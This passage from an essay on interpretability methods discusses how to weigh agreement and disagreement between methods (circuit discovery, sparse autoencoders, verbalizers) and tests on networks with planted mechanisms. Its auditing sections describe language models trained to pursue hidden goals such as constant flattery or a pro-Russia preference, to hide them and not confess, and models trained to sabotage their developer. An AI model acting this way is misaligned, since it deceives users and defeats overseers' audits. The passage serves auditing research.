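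Natural language autoencoders could have a similar weakness. A reconstructor can learn to add anything that is the same in every activation, so mentioning it in the verbalizer's description doesn't improve the reconstruction. This might apply to a goal that a model pursues all the time. The reward-model descriptions in the Haiku audit appeared most often at one token, which may have made them easier to learn.

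Two verbalizers with the same blind spot will miss the same things, and their agreement may reassure a researcher that there is nothing to find. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the verbalizer trained on the original model gave better answers and was also more independent. That won't always be true, since a model trained for longer might represent things in ways that the original's verbalizer can't read. Running both and comparing their answers takes more work, but the differences can reveal a blind spot in either.

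### Labels from weights

WeightLens, one of the two methods in Golimblevskaia and colleagues' *Circuit Insights*, avoids some of these problems by labeling features without an explainer model or a dataset. It works on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input, instead of reconstructing activations. Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction **e**, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction **d**, which it adds to the network.

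The method goes through the network from the early layers to the late ones:

1. It multiplies **e** by the vector the network uses for each token in its vocabulary. A token whose score is far above the rest, by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2, is a candidate for the label.
2. It calculates **d**′ · **e** for every feature in earlier layers, where **d**′ is that feature's decoder direction. If the result is unusually large, the earlier feature feeds strongly into this one, and its tokens become candidates too.
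3. It runs the network on each candidate token and keeps the ones that really activate the feature.
4. It merges different forms of the same word. It can also add the tokens that **d** makes the network more likely to produce, although it has no way to check these.

For a legal feature, the result might be "plaintiff, statute, hereby, court". Snippets from a biased collection of documents can't affect this list, and neither can a language model's tendency to give topic names. If an explainer model reads snippets and independently writes "legal text", the two labels agree even though they were produced in quite different ways. Both still depend on the same transcoder, so they could both describe a feature that the transcoder produced and the network doesn't use.

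A researcher also has to decide whether two labels mean the same thing when one is a list of words and the other is a phrase. Asking a language model would again rely on a judge that learned from the same data as the explainer. A better test would be to use each label to predict the feature's activity on new text. The two predictions could differ, for example, on "court" in a report on a tennis match.

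Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that WeightLens matches or exceeds existing methods on features that respond to particular words regardless of context, though their evaluation uses a language model as a judge. A feature that responds to legal text in many different wordings, including the tenant's slangy messages, has no fixed list of words, so WeightLens can't label it. For such features they offer a second method, CircuitLens, which finds the parts of each passage that caused the feature's activity, hides the rest and gives the remaining text to an explainer model.

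## When methods disagree

An explainer model might label a feature "legal text" while WeightLens lists the words "court, serve, volley". Hacking's argument from coincidence is a reason to treat a match as good evidence, but it doesn't cover a mismatch or a split in which four tools support a label and three don't.

Stegenga (2009) thinks this gap is serious because independent methods usually disagree. His example in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* is influenza. Clinicians tended to believe that people catch it only by contact or from large droplets, since outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and nurses seldom catch it from patients they haven't cared for closely. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could travel through the air. They pointed to a grounded aeroplane on which one passenger infected many others, and to mathematical models of sneezes. Health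 departments still had to choose between cheap surgical masks and expensive fitted ones. A British guideline appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how its writers had weighed one kind of study against another.

Stegenga distinguishes inconsistent results, where one supports a claim and another contradicts it, from incongruous results, which are expressed in such different terms that it takes extra assumptions to say whether they agree. Incongruous results are common in interpretability. Suppose a probe for legal text is 94% accurate, ablating a feature makes predictions on contracts slightly worse, and the explainer model labels the feature "formal prose". Whether the ablation result supports the probe or the explainer depends on how much damage each hypothesis predicts, and usually nobody has worked that out.

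Stegenga accepts that disagreement is no argument against robustness, since robustness just means agreement. But he argues that scientists most need guidance when their methods conflict, and he calls robustness "worse than useless" in those cases. He also suspects that agreement looks common because historians and philosophers mostly study successes such as Perrin's. He gives only one detailed case for his claim that disagreement is the norm, though, and calls it merely an illustration.

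*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies, using cases from clinical research, that agreement is still a valuable goal for scientists. The mesosome case supports this. Nanninga's results from frozen cells conflicted with everyone else's results from fixed cells, and explaining the conflict revealed that the fixative had produced the mesosomes. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, recommends withholding judgement while the evidence conflicts. That is sensible for a researcher who can wait, but a company may have to decide whether to release a model despite the conflict, as the health department did when choosing masks.

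### Reporting only the agreement

Unreported disagreement makes the evidence for an explanation look stronger than it is. In the earlier example, each method endorses a true explanation with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, and three independent endorsements raise the probability that a label is true from 20% to 94%. Suppose the researcher ran five such methods and two of them rejected the label. Each rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = ¼, so the combined ratio is 64 × ¼ × ¼ = 4, and the probability is 50%. If she publishes only the three endorsements, her readers will think it is 94%.

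Readers who suspect this can allow for it if they know how many methods she tried. This table shows what they should conclude if she would have published whenever at least three methods supported the label, and they hear only about the methods that did.

| Methods tried | Chance of three or more endorsements if the label is true | Chance if it is false | Probability that the label is true |
|---|---|---|---|
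| 3 | 51% | 0.8% | 94% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 32% | 44% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 79% | 24% |

With twenty methods, three endorsements are almost worthless, because a false label would get them four times out of five.

Failed checks can go unreported without any dishonesty. A probe that finds nothing looks like a bug, so the researcher changes the layer or the training passages until it works, and leaves the failures out of the paper. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, 2026) say that much of what people know about failed checks stays scattered across blog posts, social media threads and private messages. They also point out that checking small parts of other people's papers brings researchers little prestige.

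### Attribution methods and sparse autoencoders

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues described the problem for input attribution in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement and based their measures on the answers. One is the share of the most important inputs that two methods have in common. Others track whether the methods rank those inputs in the same order, or agree about which ones raised the output and which lowered it.

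These measures can give quite different results. Suppose one method ranks "hereby", "tenant" and "shall" as the three most important words in a lease, and another ranks "shall", "hereby" and "the". The lists share two words out of three, but no word has the same position in both.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Many of the data scientists they asked said they handled such conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb.

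Later that year, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju explained much of the disagreement. The methods use different neighbourhoods of an input, and none can fit the network best in all of them. Two methods can therefore differ without either being mistaken, and a user should choose the one whose neighbourhood matters for the question. Schuster and Boge's criteria would still count a conflict against both methods if they had the same goal.

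Sparse autoencoders can conflict even when only their random starting point, or seed, differs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models. TopK autoencoders, a popular design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, depended more on the seed than an older design that penalises feature activity.

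A feature that appears in only one run may still be real. If a network represents more concepts than the autoencoder has room for, each run may learn a different subset of them. Runs may also divide the same information differently, with one producing "leases" and "wills" and another "property law" and "family law". Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features should be treated as a useful way of breaking down activations, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

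Xiangchen Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired each feature from one training run with its counterpart in another and averaged the pairs' similarity, where 1 means identical features. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders reached an average of 0.80 on a language model's activations.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one is an average similarity and the other is a share of matching features. If 60% of features had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of features would have no close match in the other run. The autoencoders also differed in size and training. Still, Song and colleagues give a good reason to think that some seed dependence comes from how people build autoencoders and would shrink with better ones.

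### Many correct answers in tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained networks so small that a computer could check every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

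One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These procedures always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps, so we should be able to tell which one a network uses by looking inside it.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies that researchers generally use. In one, they looked for a circuit that reproduced the network's behaviour and then tried to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

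In the other approach, the researchers started from a candidate procedure and looked for neurons that carried out its steps. To test a match, they set one step of the procedure to the value it would have for a different input, made the corresponding change inside the network, and checked whether the two outputs still matched. Different procedures passed with perfect scores on the same network, and one procedure could pass in several parts of the network.

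Some of these conflicts are less serious than they sound. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different neurons, but a network might really perform a step in two places. Explanations that assign different procedures to the same neurons are a more serious problem. A researcher who found only one of them would think it thoroughly confirmed, and researchers usually do find only one in a large model, where nobody can check all the alternatives.

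### What happens when one analyst changes the settings

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often defensible choices within circuit discovery lead to different conclusions. The study is a single-author preprint from August 2026. It tests one model, GPT-2 small, on one task, which is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

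Mahale is concerned with regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If two competent analysts using the same tool on the same system would write contradictory documents, neither document is very useful.

The study varied seven choices, including how to score a connection's importance, what to substitute for removed activations, and how to measure whether a circuit works. Every option came from published software. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one scoring option crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required threshold, so 7,561 combinations produced a result.

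A fixed program then converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file. It recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. That allows nine statements. Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two combinations chosen at random lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

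*N* is the number of combinations, and each *n* is the number of those combinations that led to a particular statement. If three analyses say "early layers" and a fourth says "late layers", the flip rate is 1 − 6/12, or 50%.

The flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum with nine statements was about 89%. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, was that the behaviour depends on early layers and a distributed circuit. The next most common, from 28%, was that it depends on late layers and a sparse circuit. Mahale says that these contradict each other. They do if both describe where the behaviour mainly happens, but the sparse circuit might contain only the last steps of a process that the distributed one covers from the beginning.

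Mahale also compared the circuits directly using Jaccard overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. The median overlap was 4%. This exaggerates how much the circuits contradict each other, because their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. About 18% of pairs combined those two sizes.

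Comparing only circuits of the same size brought the flip rate down to about 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42%, so circuit discovery was finding something. However, both averages hide large differences between sizes:

| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
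| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit with 1,000 connections touches every component of the network, so the program always writes the same statement about it. The program also always writes the same statement about discovered circuits with 5,000 or more connections, because they include nearly everything. These circuits make up over a third of the total, so the 27% average understates how often statements differ for smaller circuits. At sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs of discovered circuits led to different statements. Discovered circuits led to different statements less often than random ones up to 200 connections, and more often from 500 to 2,000.

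Having every analyst use the same measure of whether a circuit works lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other setting, but the overall rate was still 59%. Changing the random seed, which selects the prompts in this study, made almost no difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) had already reported that small changes in data or settings gave very different circuits for the same task and model.

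### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits may share few connections and still describe the same mechanism. If a network can send the same information along several routes, a pruning program will keep one and drop the others, and a slight change in the data may change which one it keeps.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They built versions of the task from rare and common words and ran the ACDC program on each, extracting 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words differed, so a researcher might conclude that the models copy rare words in a special way.

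Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections that ACDC kept for only one condition, such as rare words, were specialised for it. They added these connections to the ones that all conditions shared. Specialised connections should have helped mainly in their own condition. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points in the condition they came from and by 73 points in the others. Repeated runs in the same condition gave a similar result. Three runs on the largest model shared only about a quarter of their connections, yet each circuit did as well on the other runs' test data as on its own.

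Makou and colleagues also checked that their procedure could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and the connections found for one rule didn't help with the other. On a grammar task, the extra connections again helped across conditions, although the researchers didn't repeat all their tests there. They looked only at connections between whole components, so the model could still treat rare words differently inside a component.

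Mahale anticipated this reply and checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. But circuits that are often right will often agree by chance. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated failures, would agree on 82% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

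Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that they were not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

That conclusion seems too strong. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that can barely do the task are poor explanations, so their disagreement is weak evidence about whether good explanations would conflict. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, but this shows only that their few failures fell on different prompts. Their successes could still have come from the same mechanism.

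The two studies also used different tools. Mahale used fast methods that estimate importance from slopes, whereas Makou and colleagues mainly used ACDC. When Makou and colleagues tried one of the fast methods at the same circuit sizes, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. They used other models and another task, so the fast method's poor performance may not explain Mahale's result. If it does, GPT-2 small may well have one mechanism for choosing the name, but an analyst couldn't rely on those fast methods to describe it.

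### Different questions and different uses

Some conflicts disappear once someone spells out what each method measures. When either "hereby" or "hereinafter" was enough for a full score, occlusion gave both words zero credit and Shapley values gave them half each. Both results are valid, because occlusion measures the effect of removing one word, while Shapley values divide the credit for the whole score. Occlusion's zeros therefore don't mean that the words don't matter.

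Lan and colleagues describe a similar case involving networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a generalisation of clock-face addition. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of how the networks do it. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their experiments differed too much to compare directly. The disagreement was useful in the end, but anyone who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no warning that its account was only partly right.

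Methods may also disagree because the network does different things on different inputs. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, rephrasing a prompt can activate a different circuit, so a single circuit may not explain the model's behaviour on a whole task. Two analysts who used different wordings could then find different circuits, each correct only for the prompts that analyst used.

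Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do or lets them control it. Suppose a company wants a monitor for legal advice, and two autoencoders give different "legal text" features. If both features flag the same conversations, including slangy ones, the company can use either, regardless of which is closer to how the network really works.

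Accepting an explanation because it predicts a system's behaviour works less well when people rely on it in untested situations. Two explanations that predict the same behaviour today may predict different things after further training or under an attack. This approach also fails when people need the explanation for its own sake. The AI Act gives a person affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. Someone refused a loan would not be satisfied with one of several contradictory explanations that predicted the refusal equally well.

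### Ways to handle conflicting results

In Makou and colleagues' copying task, keeping the connections that most analyses found worked much better than keeping only those that all of them found, at least for repeated runs of one good method. The connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, with the worst result in the largest model. Keeping those that appeared in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all but the smallest model.

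Where methods differ more, their circuits may have little in common. Two circuits of 200 connections each that overlap in 4% of their combined connections share only about 15. The shared part may also be generic. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that most of a circuit, at the level of whole components, is shared with circuits for other tasks. A researcher who kept only the common part of several legal-text circuits might end up with the parts the model uses for all text. She could check by doing the same for recipes and comparing the two results. The overlap also leaves out anything true that only one method can detect.

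Alternatively, the analyst could follow a procedure Mahale proposes. She would list every defensible combination of settings, publish the program that converts results into claims, and report the share of combinations that support the most common claim. A regulator would accept the claim only if that share reached a threshold, such as 80%, 90% or 95%. The share for GPT-2 small is 41%, below all three. The regulator wouldn't have to know which settings are best, and readers could see the analyses that disagreed.

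However, the share depends on what goes into the list. In Mahale's study, one way of measuring circuits accounted for a quarter of the planned combinations but about half of those that gave a result, because so many circuits failed the other measures. An analyst could also raise the share by adding a hundred minor variations of a favourite method, which would all have the same faults. Vague claims also get higher shares. A version of the statement with only two possible answers reached 73%, and a claim that the model uses some of its layers would reach 100%. A high share is therefore mainly evidence of stability across settings, and much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

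A researcher can also decide what will count as disagreement before she sees any results. For the legal-text feature, she might write down that the label fails if the feature is more active on the sermon than on the tenant's text messages, regardless of the results from the probe and the explainer model. This addresses part of Stegenga's problem. When methods conflict, people have to judge which evidence is most relevant, and they are tempted to choose whichever supports the answer they prefer. She would make that judgement before knowing which answer it would support.

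Mahale decided in advance that a flip rate above 20% would count as instability, and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome before running the main experiment. Lan and colleagues want auditors to ask whether researchers stated their hypotheses beforehand. They also propose a public platform where people post failed replications and trace the assumptions behind each claim. If someone showed that a concept wasn't a direction, the platform could flag every explanation that relied on that assumption. It would need many active users to work.

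Planning a comparison in advance doesn't guarantee that it is a good one. Mahale predicted that the written claims would differ by at least 10 percentage points more than the circuits' behaviour did, and the measured gap was 33 points. But the planned comparison mixed circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the gap fell below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale noticed the problem only because the paper also broke the results down by size.

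Choosing the thresholds is also difficult. To decide how much disagreement should lead her to reject a label, a researcher needs to know how often her methods disagree about true labels and about false ones. If a probe and an autoencoder conflict on 40% of true labels and 45% of false ones, a conflict has a likelihood ratio of only 0.89 and should barely change her confidence in the label. If the figures are 5% and 45%, the ratio is 0.11, and one conflict lowers the probability that a label is true from 50% to 10%. She can't get these figures from features whose meaning she is still trying to establish.

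## Testing agreement on models whose workings are known

A researcher can measure how often her methods agree on a false label by testing them on a network with a deliberately built mechanism, just as people could check a microscope on Hacking's grid because they had drawn the letters. If 10% of the false claims about such networks pass all three of her methods, she can use that figure in her calculations instead of a guess.

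Several groups have built networks whose workings are known. Nearly all of these groups measure how accurate each interpretability method is, rather than how often the methods agree when they are wrong.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The compiled network has four layers. The second gives each "x" a 1 and every other token a 0, the third averages these values over the tokens so far, and the other two do nothing. A circuit finder should therefore return the second and third layers, and a probe for the fraction should fail on anything before the third layer's output.

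Lindner and colleagues compare current interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape. Their paper concentrates on building models whose workings are known, so it doesn't measure how accurate rival methods are or how much they agree.

Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own space, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make these networks more natural by training a compression step. The counting network shrank from 14 numbers per token to 6 with no loss of accuracy. A sorting network also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It had apparently begun to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate slot for each possible position, so the program was no longer an exact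 record of what the network did.

### Trained networks with a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a network to follow a program and keep checking that it does. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, and then train on three things:

1. The network must give the right answers.
2. When the researchers replace one step's value with its value from another input, in both the program and the network, the two must still give the same answer.
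3. When they do the same to a component that has no assigned step, the network's answer must not change.

They added the third requirement because, without it, components outside the planted circuit also helped compute the output. The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The last one contains a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers proposed for the task with Mary and John, which Mahale also used.

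Gupta and colleagues say that even the circuits used as the answer key may not be entirely true. Components outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers substituted other activations, but some did when they set the activations to zero. Many researchers distrust setting activations to zero, however.

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit finders on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which patches connections one after another, did clearly better than ordinary attribution patching and about as well as a version that averages the slope over several steps. This reverses the order that Syed, Rager and Conmy found when they used circuits identified by hand as the standard. The planted circuits are a better standard, but they may have been unfair to attribution patching, which depends on slopes. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small slopes, possibly because they trained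 them to perfect scores.

They score each method separately and don't count how often two methods chose the same wrong connection.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare many more methods, mostly on ordinary models. For circuits, they measure faithfulness:

*f* = [*m*(C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(N) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, N is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves just like the whole network has an *f* of 1. Mueller and colleagues calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes and use the average distance from 1 as the score, so 0 is best.

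They also test the methods on one network with a planted circuit. The score there is the chance that a method ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give on average. Here are some results for the task with Mary and John:

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small, distance from faithful (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching of every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
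| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, slope averaged along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, with average activations as the replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes, which keep connections between components with similar vectors | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The top three methods on GPT-2 have almost identical scores, but one of them, activation patching, did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. A researcher who saw only the GPT-2 scores might have taken them as agreement. Mueller and colleagues suggest that activation patching may have suffered because it is slow and they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time. The two sets of scores come from different networks, so the low score doesn't prove that the method's GPT-2 circuit is wrong. But a good faithfulness score clearly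 can't replace a test against a known circuit.

The other half of the benchmark tests whether a chosen part of a model holds a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If it does, replacing that part's value with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Directions that researchers trained for this purpose did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. But nobody built the carrying procedure into the model, so these scores test a hypothesis about how the model works.

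Mueller and colleagues report each method's score but not the agreement between methods. A later competition on the same benchmark came closer to testing agreement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team averaged the importance scores of four methods and got the best or joint best result on one of the two faithfulness measures wherever it entered. That measure rewards circuits for favoring the right answer. On GPT-2, the pooled circuits favored it about 2.4 times as strongly as the whole network did, averaged over circuit sizes, whereas a faithful circuit should roughly match the network. The four methods were not independent, since three were variants of attribution patching and the fourth started from the scores of one of those three. The pooled method was also not scored on the planted circuit, so its results don't show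 whether averaging removes false connections or keeps the ones that all the variants score highly.

### Models with something to hide

Planting a goal in a large language model is easier than planting a circuit. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained an objective into a model and, in 2025, had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People can do this test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator.

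Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, among them constant flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour either with documents that describe it or with conversations that display it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Combining these choices gave 56 models. An AI investigator could chat with each model to identify its behaviour, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model in each of 13 set-ups and ended each attempt with ten guesses. Another model judged whether any of the ten was right.

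With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. When the target was steered towards honesty, the success rate was only 22.3%, as steered models often falsely reported faults and the investigator investigated those.

Sometimes several tools led to the same correct answer. In one version of a model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation verbalizer. But Sheshadri and colleagues report only how often each tool succeeded, not how often two tools led to the same wrong guess. Their scoring did not penalize wrong guesses as long as one of the ten was right. Agreement between tools would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because Haiku 4.5 interprets the output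 of all of them. When a model grew more and more peppy over a conversation, the investigator mistook this for sycophancy, even though transcript summaries described it directly. It might make the same mistake with evidence from another tool.

This type of answer key covers what the model does. An auditor could name the right goal even after reading a false description of an activation, as may have happened with the verbalizer in the audit of Haiku 3.5.

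Every model in this collection had something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag two harmless ones. Including harmless models is the right design, but two are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The three sabotage models also hadn't learned to conceal anything.

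Anthropic has also pooled several attempts by one agent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of the company's agents uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, a different agent found the root cause of a model's misbehaviour in 10–13% of single attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. A rule that trusted only majority findings would have failed here, because most attempts missed the root cause. Combining helped because it kept an answer that few attempts had reached.

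### Twenty answers from one verbalizer

The closest thing to a measured value for agreement comes from a single method. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) return to the secret-word game to find out how an auditor could tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested four verbalizers, each on 20 secret words with 100 prompts and three ways of asking, for 6,000 trials per verbalizer.

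One way to estimate confidence is to ask the verbalizer the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and use the most common answer's share of the total. When the secret word was "blue", a correct answer had a share of 75% and a wrong one had 10%. When the researchers asked the verbalizer how confident it was, it gave 100% for both answers.

A confidence is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, on whichever verbalizer had the largest gap, was:

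| Source of the confidence | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Agreement over twenty answers | 18 |
| Probability the verbalizer gave to its answer | 26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked to rate its confidence | 43 |
| A number the verbalizer wrote | 78 |

Agreement was therefore the most reliable choice for free-text answers, though it wasn't the best for every verbalizer. On the smaller Gemma model, the probability of the answer was off by only 4 points. Choosing from a list of the 20 words worked better, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list.

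These twenty answers come from the same weights and activations, so their agreement shows stability, not robustness. A mistake that a verbalizer makes every time gets a share of 100%. Torrielli and colleagues found many wrong answers, such as "secret" and "password", which the verbalizer often took from the question.

The results also show that the strength of agreement as evidence depends on the amount of randomness. With little randomness, the verbalizer for the larger Qwen model mostly repeated itself, although only 23% of its answers were right, and the gap between agreement and accuracy was 48 points. With more randomness, the gap fell to about 10 points. Torrielli and colleagues recommend choosing the setting so that average agreement matches accuracy on a few words with known answers, and found that five words were enough. Agreement among different methods also needs calibration, which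 is much harder to do.

### The experiment that would settle it

Such an experiment could go as follows for the claim that a component represents legal text:

1. Researchers build some networks with a component for legal text and others, otherwise alike, with a component for formal prose. The claim is true of the first group and false of the second.
2. They do the same for many other concepts, and add networks that store a concept in a form the tools don't expect, such as months on a circle.
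3. Other people apply a probe, an ablation test and an explainer model with a scorer to every network. They don't know which claims are true, and they haven't tuned the tools on these networks.
4. The researchers report how many true claims and how many false claims got three endorsements, two, one or none.

Suppose there are 500 claims of each kind, and that the methods have the accuracy and the 10% chance of a shared fault from the earlier example. The expected result would be:

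| Endorsements | True claims | False claims | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 54 | 4.7 | 54% |
| 2 | 192 | 43 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 48 | 173 | 0.28 | 6% |
| 0 | 4 | 230 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

Unanimity would be hardly stronger evidence than two endorsements out of three, and a researcher would see at once that the methods share a fault. She should use the ratio, not the share of unanimous claims that were true. That share is 83% here only because the researchers made half the claims true.

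She needs to test the methods on many false claims before their agreement can support a strong conclusion. Raising her confidence from 20% to 95% takes a ratio of 76, so if three methods jointly endorse about half of the true claims, they must jointly endorse fewer than one in 150 false claims. Even if they endorsed none of the false claims she tested, she would need to test about 450 to be reasonably sure that the rate was that low.

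None of the benchmarks above reports such a table, though someone may have published one elsewhere. Part of it might take little new work. Gupta and colleagues have already run five circuit finders on 16 networks with planted circuits, where any connection a finder chooses outside the planted circuit is an error. Counting how many of these wrong connections several finders chose would give a first estimate for circuits. Labels are harder because the training method plants steps in whole components, and feature-finding tools would need variables planted in smaller parts of a component. Gupta and colleagues leave that to future work.

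### Planted mechanisms may not resemble learned ones

A rate measured on planted mechanisms may be wrong for learned ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of its activations in a way that people can often read, whereas a goal that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Karvonen and colleagues used verbalizers on models whose makers had mixed in 90% ordinary chat data to avoid such easily read traces. *Would this change your answer* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours helps with natural ones.

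Even among models with planted behaviours, results depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51% for the easiest type of model, which learned its behaviour from documents, and 22% for the hardest, which learned it from conversations and was trained more strongly not to confess. Tools that look inside the model helped with the easiest type, but on average they did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training against confessing.

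Defenders of planted tests usually answer that the tests set a minimum standard. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one job won't find one in a large model, and Lindner and colleagues also call their networks a minimum bar. This is mostly right, but attribution patching may be an exception. If small slopes caused its poor results, it failed because of how the researchers trained the networks, and it might do better on a naturally trained network.

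A better reply is to plant the same mechanism in several ways and see whether the value of agreement changes. *Pando* (2026) trains a model to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule over ten named fields. An AI agent then sees ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and has to predict new ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) takes 80 such rules, with an original and a retrained model for each, and runs nine tools on both. It again scores each tool by a single accuracy, but the same design would work for agreement. If three endorsements had a likelihood ratio of about 5 however the rule was planted, we could reasonably expect a similar ratio in a natural model. If the ratio ranged from 2 to 60, a careful researcher would use 2.

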